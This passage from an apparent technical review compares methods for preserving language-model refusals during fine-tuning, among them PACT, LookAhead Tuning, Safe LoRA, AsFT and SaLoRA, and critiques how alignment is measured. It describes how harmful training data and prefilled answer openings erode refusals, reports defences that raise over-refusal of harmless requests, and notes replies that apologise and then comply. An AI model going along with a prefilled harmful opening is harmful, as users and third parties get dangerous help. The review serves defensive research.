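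Maths problems are a common but usually weak test of these recipes. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models with LoRA, three times each per dataset. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs and training on Dolly did so in 18, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 points for both. Narrow tasks changed harmful compliance by only a few points, except that maths training raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. A model that stays safe during maths training with one of these recipes may therefore have stayed safe without it.

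### Holding a few words in place

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular tokens instead of particular positions. Their method, PACT, works as follows:

1. The aligned model answers a set of harmful requests. At each point in those answers, PACT compares the probabilities that the aligned model and its base model give to every possible next token. If the aligned model gives "cannot" 0.7 and the base model gives it 0.1, the difference is 0.6.
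2. PACT averages the differences and keeps the 50 tokens with the largest. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also a comma and "or".
3. During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty that covers only these 50 tokens and gives more weight to those with larger differences.
4. The reference for this penalty is a mixture of the aligned model's predictions with and without the user's prompt. This limits the influence of any harmful prompts in the training data.

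Only the first two steps use the base model. Each aligned model needs its own list of tokens, but one list would serve all of a firm's customers, and the firm could then delete the base model. The aligned model has to run at every training step.

In the main experiments, one tenth of the training data was openly harmful. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on such a mixture to sort news stories, it complied with 95% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A KL penalty on the full vocabulary lowered this to 73%, and restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered it to 69%. Weighting the tokens brought it to 51.5%, and adding predictions made without the prompt to the reference brought it to 10.5%. The choice of tokens, which gives the paper its title, therefore contributed much less than the change of reference. When the task was maths, compliance was still 29.5% with the complete method.

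There is little evidence on how well PACT works with harmless training data. Training on news stories raised compliance with HarmBench's harmful requests from 7% to 8% without PACT, while compliance with PACT was 6%. Accuracy was 90.9% without PACT and 88.6% with it.

PACT may strengthen refusal as well as preserve it. It applies its weights to the aligned model's probabilities but not to the fine-tuned model's, so the penalty isn't at its lowest when the two models agree. If the aligned model gives two listed tokens equal probability, and one has three times the weight of the other, the penalty pulls the fine-tuned model towards a split of 75% to 25%. This favours the tokens most typical of refusals. It could explain why Llama-3.1-8B, after training on maths and harmful data with PACT, complied with 0% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 9.5% for the original aligned model. The obvious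 risk is over-refusal, which the paper's measures of task accuracy and harmful compliance don't directly capture.

On Llama-3.1-8B, PACT made training take 1.6 times as long and raised memory use from 18.7 GB to 34 GB. The extra 15 GB is about the size of a second copy of the model, so using the same model with its LoRA adapter switched off as the reference would probably save most of it. Training with the constrained loss on opening tokens took 1.5 times as long as ordinary training and used 21.9 GB.

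Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, propose a simpler method, safety token regularization. They pick a word from typical refusals, such as "I" or "cannot", and add to the loss

**λ × (aligned model's score − fine-tuned model's score)²**

for that word, averaged over every position in the text. The method needs neither a base model nor safety examples, and Bach and Tran tested it on Alpaca, which reliably does damage. With a LoRA adapter of rank 32, ordinary training left Llama-2-7B-Chat complying with 31.7% of harmful requests. Holding the score of "I" in place reduced this to 0%, and holding "cannot" reduced it to 0.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, either word reduced the rate from 14.5% to 1.5%, almost exactly the aligned model's 1.4%. The loss on held-out Alpaca examples rose from 0.79 to at most 0.81, so the model still learned the task. Each training step took 1.34 times as long.

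These are some of the best results for harmless data, but the explanation for them is doubtful. Bach and Tran found that holding the scores of randomly chosen tokens in place also made the model safer. Holding a token's score in place also doesn't fix its probability. If "I" scores 5 and "Sure" scores 2, and there are no other options, the model opens with "I" 95% of the time. If training raises the score of "Sure" to 8, the probability of "I" falls to 5%, but the penalty is still zero because the score of "I" hasn't changed. A more likely explanation is that every token's score depends on the same final internal state, so holding almost any score in place limits how far that state can move. The method would then be a general penalty that takes little compute, rather than a targeted one.

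The strength λ also has to be chosen carefully. Bach and Tran generally used larger values for riskier data, but a company may not know how risky its data are until it has tested a fine-tuned model.

### Giving away the start of the answer

A company can get a similar effect without touching the loss. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LookAhead Tuning*, edit the training prompts so that they reveal how the answer begins. In the "real" version, each prompt ends with the first six tokens of its answer:

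- **Prompt:** the maths problem, followed by "The answer begins with: In one hour, there are"
- **Answer:** the original answer, which starts with those words

The training prompt previews the opening of the answer, so the model can copy it and has little to learn there. If the preview raises the probability of the first token from 0.05 to 0.98, the gradient on that token's score falls from 0.95 to 0.02. The rest of the answer still trains the model as usual. Prompts contain no preview when the model is in use.

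The "virtual" version puts the stock sentence "Let's solve this problem." in both the prompt and the start of the answer, which avoids revealing any of the real answer. A string of random letters worked nearly as well, which supports the idea that the sentence only has to take up the first few tokens. The real version adds 1.7% to training time and the virtual one adds 2.6%. Neither needs a reference model.

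### Training without the safety prompt

Many operators place a safety prompt before every conversation that tells the model to be helpful but avoid harmful content. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that including the same prompt in the training data makes the loss of safety worse. The paper recommends leaving the prompt out of training and adding it back when the model is in use, a strategy it calls "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

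The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests in DirectHarm4, with task scores in brackets. The set has 400 direct requests from categories where fine-tuned models often fail to refuse. With the safety prompt, the aligned models complied with at most about 1% of them.

| Model and training data | Safety prompt in training and use | Safety prompt only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 18.1% (33.5) | 1.1% (30.0) |
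| GPT-3.5 Turbo, maths | 27.0% (73.1) | 4.5% (72.4) |
| Llama 2 7B, medical conversations | 3.8% (0.846) | 1.5% (0.846) |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenOrca instructions | 21.5% (53.0) | 2.5% (66.0) |

Fine-tuning without the safety prompt and restoring it afterwards adds nothing to the cost of training, and it helped with disguised requests that safety examples had missed. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that begin like a school maths problem and end by asking for something harmful. A Llama model trained on maths and 2,483 safety examples, with the safety prompt used in both training and testing, complied with 12% of them. A model trained on maths alone, with the safety prompt used only in testing, complied with 5%.

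The protection depends on the safety prompt. The maths-trained Llama complied with 1.1% of the DirectHarm4 requests with the prompt and 11% without it. An operator who controls the prompt can include it, but a company that releases its weights can't make anyone use it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows quite why the strategy works. Perhaps fine-tuning teaches the model to comply with requests in the format it saw during training, and the safety prompt makes later requests look different.

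With no safety prompt at either stage, the model in the OpenOrca experiment complied with only 2.1% of AdvBench requests but 36.3% of DirectHarm4 requests. The near-zero compliance rates that Kim and colleagues measured after training on ORCA may therefore partly reflect requests that were easy to refuse.

### Answers in the model's own words

In self-distillation, the aligned model rewrites the training answers before being trained on them. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the model each request and its original answer, ask it to write its own version, and then fine-tune as usual. For maths, they use the new version only if its final answer matches the original's. Updates tend to be smaller because the model already assigns high probability to its own wording. In Fraser and colleagues' control experiment,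 training Llama on its own answers did far less damage, which is consistent with this explanation.

Yang and colleagues used LoRA on Llama-2-7b-chat and counted refusals by keyword. Rewriting the training answers reduced harmful compliance from 18.3% to 3.7% after training on Dolly and from 13.5% to 3.9% after Alpaca. After maths training, it fell only from 17.9% to 12.9%, while accuracy rose from 31.9% to 34.4%. The extra computation is generating every training answer once, and training needs no reference model.

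In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it writes unaided rather than from rewrites of someone else's solutions. Elcock and colleagues tried a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model when a program confirms its answer. Across four models, alignment scores moved by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 5.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, and task accuracy still improved. They describe this training as anchored by a KL penalty, so the smaller change in alignment may not be due entirely to the model learning from its own answers. The method also requires tasks with checkable answers, which excludes much of what a tutor does.

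On-policy self-distillation replaces the reward with a teacher, usually a frozen copy of the same model that has been given safety instructions. The student writes an answer, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions at each token. The divergence is normally KL(student ‖ teacher). *PolicyAlign* (2026) explains that this discourages the student from giving probability to anything that has low probability under the teacher. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) found that this method balanced safety and reasoning better than training on answers written in advance, with a gain of 8.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

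These methods add safety to a model rather than protecting it while it learns a company's task. *EOPSA* (2026) also reports that in these methods, once the student has started an answer badly, the teacher's guidance breaks down later in that answer. This weakness matters for any method built around the opening of an answer.

### Is guarding the opening enough?

Liu and colleagues compared several of these recipes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the HEx-PHI requests. In another test, they supplied the first three tokens of a harmful answer and had the model continue. The "started" columns show harmful compliance in that test.

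| Training method | Summaries: task score | Harmful compliance | Started | Maths: task score | Harmful compliance | Started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 25.1 | 0.6% | 9.7% | 26.7 | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.7 | 30.9% | 69.4% | 42.9 | 3.3% | 53.0% |
| Constrained opening tokens | 50.1 | 30.3% | 63.9% | 35.6 | 1.2% | 49.7% |
| Self-distillation | 30.9 | 7.3% | 47.3% | 34.3 | 3.9% | 38.8% |
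| LookAhead, real | 51.1 | 5.2% | 50.6% | 38.2 | 1.5% | 39.4% |
| LookAhead, virtual | 51.7 | 3.3% | 43.3% | 40.8 | 0.6% | 37.6% |

The virtual version of LookAhead Tuning did best overall, but its inventors ran the test themselves, on only one model. Self-distillation protected refusal fairly well but barely taught the model to summarise. The summary score counts words shared with a human-written summary, and a model that learns from its own rewrites keeps its own style. A company that fine-tunes mainly to teach a model the company's format would lose that benefit with self-distillation.

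Qi and colleagues reported that the constrained loss held harmful compliance to 3.2% after training on summaries, but Liu and colleagues, who say they followed the same set-up, measured 30.3%. The two papers' results for maths roughly agree. Until someone explains the difference on summaries, a company should not count on achieving 3.2%.

The "started" columns, which are the best test of this, suggest that guarding the opening isn't enough. After maths training with virtual previews, the model refused direct requests as reliably as the aligned model. But when someone wrote the first three tokens of its answer, it complied 37.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the aligned model. Ordinary maths training raised compliance with direct requests by less than three points, but compliance rose to 53.0% when the answer was started for the model. Maths data may therefore do considerable damage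 that a standard refusal test doesn't detect.

This matters most when users can write the start of the model's answer. Anyone who runs the model's weights can do that, and a jailbreak that gets the model to open with an agreeable sentence has much the same effect. It is harder for a customer who can only type into a chat window. PACT and safety token regularization apply their penalties throughout the answer, so they might hold up better, but their main tests let the model write its own opening.

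Qi and colleagues also tried to make alignment deeper before any task training. They built 256 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request, half of them after it has begun a harmful answer of up to 100 tokens. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, they mixed these with harmless Alpaca requests that it had answered itself. After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a harmful answer 2.8% of the time when given the first five tokens, down from 42.1%, and 4.5% of the time when given the first 40. A judge preferred its answers to ordinary requests over an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its refusals less, although training on harmful examples could still break them.

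## Limiting which weights may change

A penalty on a model's predictions covers only the training text, while a limit on how its weights change would apply even to requests nobody anticipated. But setting such a limit requires knowing which weight changes could weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests.

Several methods assume that refusal depends on a **safety subspace**, a small set of directions in the space of possible weights. A direction is a pattern of change across many weights, such as raising one weight by 0.2 for every 0.1 subtracted from another. If refusal depends on a few directions and new tasks mostly need others, training could avoid those few and still teach the new tasks nearly as well. Earlier experiments give some reason to think this could work. Springer and colleagues recount that changing one particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while changing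 a random 3% had a negligible effect.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the difference between the aligned and base weights to locate these directions. Their method starts after ordinary LoRA training has finished, and treats each weight matrix that the adapter modifies separately:

1. Compute the weight difference, V = W_aligned − W_base.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
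3. Multiply the adapter's update ΔW by C. The result, CΔW, favours the directions in which alignment training moved the weights most.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
5. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave ΔW alone.

Imagine a layer with only two weights, which alignment training moved from (1.0, 1.0) to (1.0, 1.5). V is then (0, 0.5) and ‖V‖ is 0.5. Multiplying by C deletes any change to the first weight and halves any change to the second. With τ at 0.35, three possible updates turn out as follows:

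| Update ΔW | CΔW | Similarity | Final update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | (0, 0.05) | 0.32 | (0, 0.05) |
| (0.1, 0.3) | (0, 0.15) | 0.95 | (0.1, 0.3) |
| (0, −0.5) | (0, −0.25) | 1 | (0, −0.5) |

The first update is mostly perpendicular to V, so Safe LoRA reduces it. The second is left unchanged, including its perpendicular part. The third returns the layer exactly to the base model's weights, and Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged too, because the similarity doesn't depend on whether an update moves forwards or backwards along V. Real updates are unlikely to reverse alignment so exactly, but the method would not stop one that did.

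C is a fast approximation of the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which takes about 250 times as long to compute. When V is square and has an inverse, the exact formula reduces to the identity, which leaves every update unchanged. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square, yet they report that the exact version cut the average harmfulness of a model trained on harmful data from 4.66 to 1.18 on a five-point scale. Their calculation must have differed from the formula, perhaps through rounding errors. C doesn't reduce to the identity in this way, but it changes the size of an update as well as its direction, as the halving in the example shows.

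After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 86.7% of harmful requests without using a refusal phrase. Safe LoRA cut this to 6.7% and raised the MT-Bench score from 5.06 to 5.62. The 86.7% probably exaggerates the damage, since GPT-4 rated the same model's harmfulness at only 2.25 out of 5 on average. Safe LoRA lowered that rating to 1.09, close to the original model's 1.06.

The results for purely harmful data are less impressive than they look, because deleting the adapter would have had almost the same effect. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer in that experiment, and the model's harmful compliance, harmfulness and MT-Bench score were all almost exactly what they had been before fine-tuning.

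Fine-tuning on harmless conversation summaries is a better test, because the model had something to learn. Ordinary LoRA raised Llama 2's summary score from 34% to 49.6% and its harmful compliance from 3.0% to 9.7%. Safe LoRA changed only seven of the 64 adapted matrices, and the model then scored 51.0% on summaries with harmful compliance of 3.9%. There was little to repair in Llama 3, where harmful compliance went from 7.3% to 7.0% and the summary score fell by 1.4 points.

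Safe LoRA needs the base model only once, to compute V. The C matrices for the 64 matrices in Llama 2 take up about 2.1 GB at 2 bytes per number. One set would work for every customer, as with PACT's list of tokens.

Choosing Safe LoRA's threshold is harder. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 for the summaries. *CSULoRA* (2026) found that this value left almost every part of the adapter unchanged, so it used the released code's default of 0.5. After adversarial fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with 60.6% of harmful requests without Safe LoRA and 62.1% with it. A second model complied with 4.0% with Safe LoRA. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95. It also reports poor results when Mistral's own instruction-tuned model supplied the aligned weights, and concludes that the method needs a strongly aligned starting model.

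### AsFT

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply a similar idea during training. If P is the projection onto the alignment directions, they minimise

**task loss + λ‖(I − P)ΔW‖²**

The second term penalises the part of the update that lies outside those directions. In the two-weight example, the update (0.3, 0.1) has a penalty of 0.09λ, while the one that undoes alignment has no penalty at all. AsFT needs the base model once, before training, but uses the projection at every step. (The paper defines P by the exact formula, which would make the penalty zero for most square matrices, so the code presumably does something else.)

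The justification is an experiment in which the researchers shifted models' weights by hand. Llama 2's weights could move about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the direction of harmful training before the model became unsafe, and Qwen-2's about 44 times as far. The researchers describe the safe region as a narrow basin, long in the alignment direction and steep-sided in the harmful one.

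Most of the fine-tuning tests of AsFT used a mix of 10% openly harmful data and 90% task data. Across four tasks, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers 35.5% of the time after ordinary LoRA training, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with AsFT. Average task accuracy was 63.1% with ordinary LoRA, 62.2% with Safe LoRA and 65.6% with AsFT. There is much less evidence that AsFT helps when the training data is harmless. After training on clean news stories, the rate of unsafe answers was 2.4% without AsFT and 1.6% with it, so there was hardly any damage to prevent.

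AsFT may work mainly by keeping the whole update small. The cosine similarity between harmful updates and the alignment direction averaged about 0.0006, so less than a millionth of an update's squared length lay along that direction. AsFT penalises the rest of the update, which is almost all of it. This would also explain why penalising movement *along* the alignment direction failed to reduce harmful answers, since there was so little of it. The similarity figure is only a rough guide, because it treats alignment as a single direction, whereas the method works with whole matrices. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on the size of the update would show whether direction matters.

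Another version, for firms without the base model, uses harmful training data to find the dangerous directions. On news stories mixed with harmful data, it reduced unsafe answers from 17.6% to 9.6%, while the version that uses the base model reduced them to 4.0%.

### SaLoRA

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, avoid the base model altogether. They run about 300 harmful prompts, each with a safe answer, through the aligned model and record what each adapted layer outputs. For each layer, they find the 32 directions that account for most of these outputs and collect them in a matrix U. The layer's update then passes through a fixed filter:

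**C = I − UUᵀ**

This filter stops the adapter from changing that layer's output along the 32 protected directions. The filter makes training harder, so the method also uses a sample of the task data to choose better starting values for A and B. Without these starting values, the model learned its task less well than with ordinary LoRA. After training, the firm multiplies B by the filter, so it doesn't have to keep the filter. The saved file is twice the size of an ordinary adapter.

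SaLoRA keeps the kind of change that Safe LoRA removes. If the protected direction in the two-weight example were the second weight, SaLoRA would turn the update (0.3, 0.1) into (0.3, 0), whereas Safe LoRA turned it into (0, 0.05). Safe LoRA and AsFT are based on the assumption that movement along the alignment directions is safe, while SaLoRA is based on the assumption that updates should avoid the safety directions. These assumptions don't strictly contradict each other, because the methods find their directions differently. If both approaches reduce harm, one explanation is that removing a large part of almost any update helps.

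The SaLoRA paper compares the two methods after one epoch of training on Alpaca. Llama Guard judged the answers, and these are the shares it marked as unsafe for adapters of rank 16:

| Model | Aligned | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
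| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

This is good evidence on harmless data, but the test favours SaLoRA. Li, Si and colleagues used 70% of the AdvBench requests to build the filter and the other 30% to test it. A fairer test would use requests from another collection, because a firm can't know in advance what its users will ask. The filter also protects each layer only from its own adapter. Adapters in earlier layers can still change a later layer's input, and that layer's frozen weights can carry the change into the protected directions.

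In a separate test on common-sense reasoning, SaLoRA scored 62.9% on average and gave no unsafe answers, while ordinary LoRA scored 59.2% and gave 7.8% unsafe answers. Preparing the filter and starting values took about seven minutes, in addition to three hours of training.

The three methods have these requirements:

| Method | Base model | Extra data | When the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
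| Safe LoRA | Once, to compute V | None | After training |
| AsFT | Once, to compute V | None | Throughout training |
| SaLoRA | Not needed | About 300 harmful prompts with safe answers, and some task data | Throughout training |

### When refusal rises above its starting rate

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently tested SaLoRA on two smaller models. They trained each model on 5,000 Alpaca examples for one epoch and asked it 100 harmful questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 82% of them before training, 95% after ordinary LoRA and 99% after SaLoRA. Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 100%, 99% and 99%, respectively.

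These runs don't show that SaLoRA prevents alignment erosion, because ordinary LoRA caused almost none. The gap between 95% and 99% is only four questions. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning runs differing only in their random seed differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and as much as 26, so a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

It's surprising that ordinary LoRA raised Llama's refusal rate by 13 points, since training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs. A change in the wording of Llama's responses might explain the rise, if Li, Liu and colleagues counted refusals by keyword here, as they did in other experiments. Small LoRA runs sometimes do little damage, but that wouldn't explain an increase.

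Some of the rise from 82% to 99% may also come from the model refusing more requests in general, which the SaLoRA runs couldn't detect because they didn't include harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found such an increase when they trained Mistral-7B on three tasks in a row while mixing in 500 safety-related examples. Harmful compliance fell by an average of 51.1 points from its starting level, but refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose by 53.4 points. Task scores barely changed. When the model instead learned to match its original predictions on the same 500 examples, harmful compliance fell by 5.4 points and over-refusal rose by 5.1.

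SaLoRA offers much less protection when the data are openly harmful. When Li, Liu and colleagues made 5% of the training examples harmful, Llama refused 4% of harmful questions after ordinary LoRA and 16% after SaLoRA. Qwen refused 6% and 12%, respectively.

### Are safety directions separate from useful ones?

All three methods assume that they can limit harmful changes more than useful ones. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They built candidate safety subspaces from the strongest directions in the difference between aligned and base weights, then repeated the tests with models that had received only safety training.

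First, they trained the models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. About the same share of both kinds of update lay inside it, no more than in a random subspace of the same size. For both kinds, the part inside had more effect than an equally large random part. The maths models kept more of their new skill, and the harmful models more of their harmfulness. The two kinds of update should have behaved differently if the subspace were specific to safety. Alignment seems instead to have moved the weights in directions where any change has a large effect, good or bad.

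Next, they mixed four parts maths with one part harmful answers, which is closer to what a filter should handle. Training on the mixture raised Qwen2.5-3B's maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and its average harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping only the part of the update in the strongest half of the alignment directions gave 65% and 1.69. A random subspace of the same size gave 64% and 1.57, which is arguably a better trade-off. Removing the strongest alignment directions didn't help either, because it reduced maths skill more than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

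They also compared the main directions of different updates and found the most overlap between the harmful and maths updates. If safety depended on a single subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because one increases safety and the other reduces it.

These results are a serious problem for Safe LoRA and AsFT, which take their directions from the same weight difference. They suggest that much of the benefit may come from shrinking the update, which a firm can do without a subspace by averaging the fine-tuned and aligned models. Safe LoRA changes only the few layers where the update looks most suspicious, but this may not avoid the problem. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated their weight tests one layer at a time and found no layer that separated safety from general learning.

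A fourth experiment looked at the models' internal states instead of their weights, which makes it more relevant to SaLoRA. Harmful prompts and maths prompts produced states in overlapping subspaces, and two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because states that share a subspace can still be distinguishable. For example, points at +1 and −1 on a line occupy the same one-dimensional subspace, but a threshold separates them perfectly. Cao and colleagues' linear test for harmfulness works even in models that have stopped refusing, so the models do represent the difference.

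Ponkshe and colleagues also studied damage from openly harmful data. With a harmless dataset such as Alpaca, the side effects on refusal might be easier to separate from what the data teaches. With Llama 2 fine-tuned on summaries, Safe LoRA reduced harmful compliance without lowering the task score, which is a small piece of evidence that this is sometimes possible. Removing the update from seven randomly chosen matrices would be a useful comparison.

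### Curving back towards the subspace

Even if a separate safety subspace exists, avoiding it at the start of training won't be enough if the training path later bends towards it, as it does in Springer and colleagues' curvature theory. They argue that a projection based on the starting point is a snapshot that needs continual updating.

This is a good objection to methods that check only the first gradient, such as ranking the training examples before training begins. It applies less clearly to a limit that stays in force. Let P keep the part of a movement that lies in the original sensitive directions. If every training step follows (I − P)g instead of the ordinary gradient g, then

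**P(θ(t) − θ(0)) = 0**

however long training lasts and however sharply the path would otherwise have curved. The fourth-power law describes unrestricted training, so it doesn't apply here. Safe LoRA has a different answer to the objection, because it examines the finished update and doesn't need to know what route the weights took.

A fixed filter would protect the wrong directions if the sensitive ones rotated as the weights changed. Springer and colleagues treat this rotation as a minor correction early in training, the only part their theory covers. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a fixed filter to fail early, though it might fail in a long training run. SaLoRA might also protect the wrong directions from the start, because it chooses them from a layer's outputs rather than from the sensitivity that the theory uses.

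A defender could recompute the subspace every few hundred steps and project again. For SaLoRA, this would mean running the 300 harmful prompts through the model each time, which should take little compute. However, the filter would have to be computed from a model that still refuses harmful prompts, or it would start to preserve the weakened safety behavior.

The evidence for limits that act throughout training is encouraging but indirect. SaLoRA did better than Safe LoRA's single projection in the SaLoRA paper's tests, but the two methods differ in much more than timing. *RefusalGuard* (2026) penalises changes to a model's internal states that fall within a refusal subspace. On Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced harmful compliance more than the methods it was compared with on three sets of requests. Neither result compares a fixed subspace with an updated one. *CSULoRA* weakens the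 suspicious parts of an update instead of removing them by projection. This made the Llama model that Safe LoRA had failed to protect safer than it was before fine-tuning, but lowered its instruction-following score by 3.8 points.

Refusal may not depend on preserving the original directions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction in each model's internal states that best distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. Training on explicit refusals turned this direction further from the original than training to match the original predictions did, yet it led to less harmful compliance. In Llama, most refusals remained even when the researchers removed the direction completely.

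## What counts as preserved alignment

Unchanged weights and internal states are a poor definition of preserved alignment, because a model can keep refusing after losing the internal direction that seemed to produce its refusals. Most researchers look at the model's answers to harmful requests instead. But a model with a low harmful compliance rate may also refuse harmless requests, or apologise and then give the harmful help. It may give dangerous advice on subjects the test leaves out, or stop refusing the next time someone trains it.

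### A model that refuses everything

Refusing everything is the easiest of these failures to detect, because the task score also drops sharply. A tutor that refuses a few more harmless questions than before is harder to spot. "Preserved" should therefore mean that the fine-tuned model behaves much like the original aligned model, both on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them. A repair that lowers harmful compliance below its original level but raises over-refusal changes the model's alignment rather than preserving it.

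A fine-tuned model can meet this definition and still be unsafe if the starting model was unsafe. Perfect preservation would leave Mistral-7B complying with nearly one in four of the HEx-PHI requests.

### Refusal phrases and judge models

A phrase search checks whether an answer contains words such as "I cannot". A judge model classifies the answer as a whole, usually as safe or harmful. The two can disagree about the same reply to a request for help with a burglary:

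| Reply | Phrase search | Judge of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A plain refusal | Refusal | Safe |
| An apology, then instructions for the burglary | Refusal | Harmful |
| Advice on protecting one's own home, with no apology | Compliance | Safe |
| One meaningless sentence, repeated | Compliance | Usually safe |
| The letter "B" | Compliance | Sometimes harmful |

The second row describes a model that opens with a refusal and then complies. Paramkusham counted an answer as a refusal if its first 600 characters contained any of 24 phrases, so an apology followed by instructions would count as a refusal. Chawla and colleagues saw this pattern in the maths model they tested with AlignBeam.

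Phrase searches also miss real refusals. The curly apostrophes that distorted Paramkusham's results for legal training distorted the results even more for a Llama model with an adapter trained on safety data. The model appeared to comply with 98.5% of harmful requests, but the corrected figure was 10.5%.

In the AlignBeam experiments, the two kinds of scoring gave very different results for the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B. Only 16.9% of its answers to harmful requests contained a refusal phrase, but judge models rated 49.1% of the answers safe. As a base model, it sometimes replied with incoherent or repetitive text. The judges were right to rate such text safe, since it doesn't help anyone do harm, but it isn't evidence of alignment.

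Chawla and colleagues use phrase matching as their main measure and call it conservative, because nonsense responses inflate the starting score under a judge. But phrase matching shows a larger gain for their own method, AlignBeam, than the judges do. With their AdvBench and HarmBench results for this model pooled, AlignBeam raised the phrase-matching score by about 74 points, to 91%, and the judges' score by about 48 points, to 97%. The phrase-matching gain is the right one for measuring how often the model explicitly refuses, but the judges' gain is more relevant to how often a user gets harmful help.

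Judge models also disagree with one another, partly because some measure compliance and others measure harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both kinds to score models trained on Alpaca and usually found more compliance than harm, since a model can answer a dubious request safely. For the smallest Llama, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth epochs, its harmful answers became less common while its compliance rose overall.

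A compliance score is also a poor measure of how bad an answer is. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a mother-in-law, and the judge counted both replies as compliance. One was a harmless remark about the economy, which a toxicity classifier scored at 0.04 out of 1. The other was a list of crude insults, which scored 0.90.

### Where to draw the line

Some judges score answers on a scale, so researchers have to choose which scores count as failures. Qi and colleagues count only the worst score, 5 out of 5. Suppose ten answers all scored 1 before fine-tuning and four of them score 4 afterwards. The average rises from 1 to 2.2, and the share scoring at least 4 rises from zero to 40%, but the share scoring 5 is still zero. Counting only the worst score is reasonable for measuring severe harm, but it can miss the start of a decline.

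Cut-offs differ just as much on scales of 0 to 100, where higher is better. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) uses 80, because its starting model never scored lower. An answer that scores 60 would therefore count as misaligned only in the second paper. The cut-off of 80 suits a test of preservation better, because it counts every answer worse than any the original model gave.

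### The same model with a different score

In 2025 Fraser and colleagues showed that trivial changes in set-up can shift a fine-tuned model's safety score. They varied the random seed used in training, and they also gave the same model the same 440 harmful requests five times at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to the choice of each token. The scores varied from run to run, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the models they came from. When asked for abuse of Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model criticised the user in one run and produced racist abuse in another.

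Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one model might have reached the opposite conclusion.

Stable training doesn't guarantee stable refusals. In Paramkusham's ordinary fine-tuning runs, the loss on held-out data barely changed with the seed. But when he mixed supposed safety data into financial training for Gemma-2 2B, harmful compliance rates were 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% across three seeds. The safety data came from a general collection of preferred answers, most of them helpful rather than refusals. Training on that collection alone raised the model's harmful compliance from 1.5% to 24.5%.

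The choice of test requests can reverse a result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths and used the same judge to identify harmful answers in every test. After training, the model gave harmful answers much less often than before on Sorry-Bench, but more often on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails.

Their test of Safe LoRA on the same maths task shows that results also depend on which saved version of a model researchers report. Ordinary LoRA gave 68.5% accuracy and 6.9% harmful answers. The most accurate Safe LoRA version had 67.8% accuracy and 3.2% harmful answers, while the safest had 49.7% and 2.5%. Depending on which version it reported, a paper could present Safe LoRA as losing almost no accuracy or about 19 points.

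### Harmful advice where nobody tested

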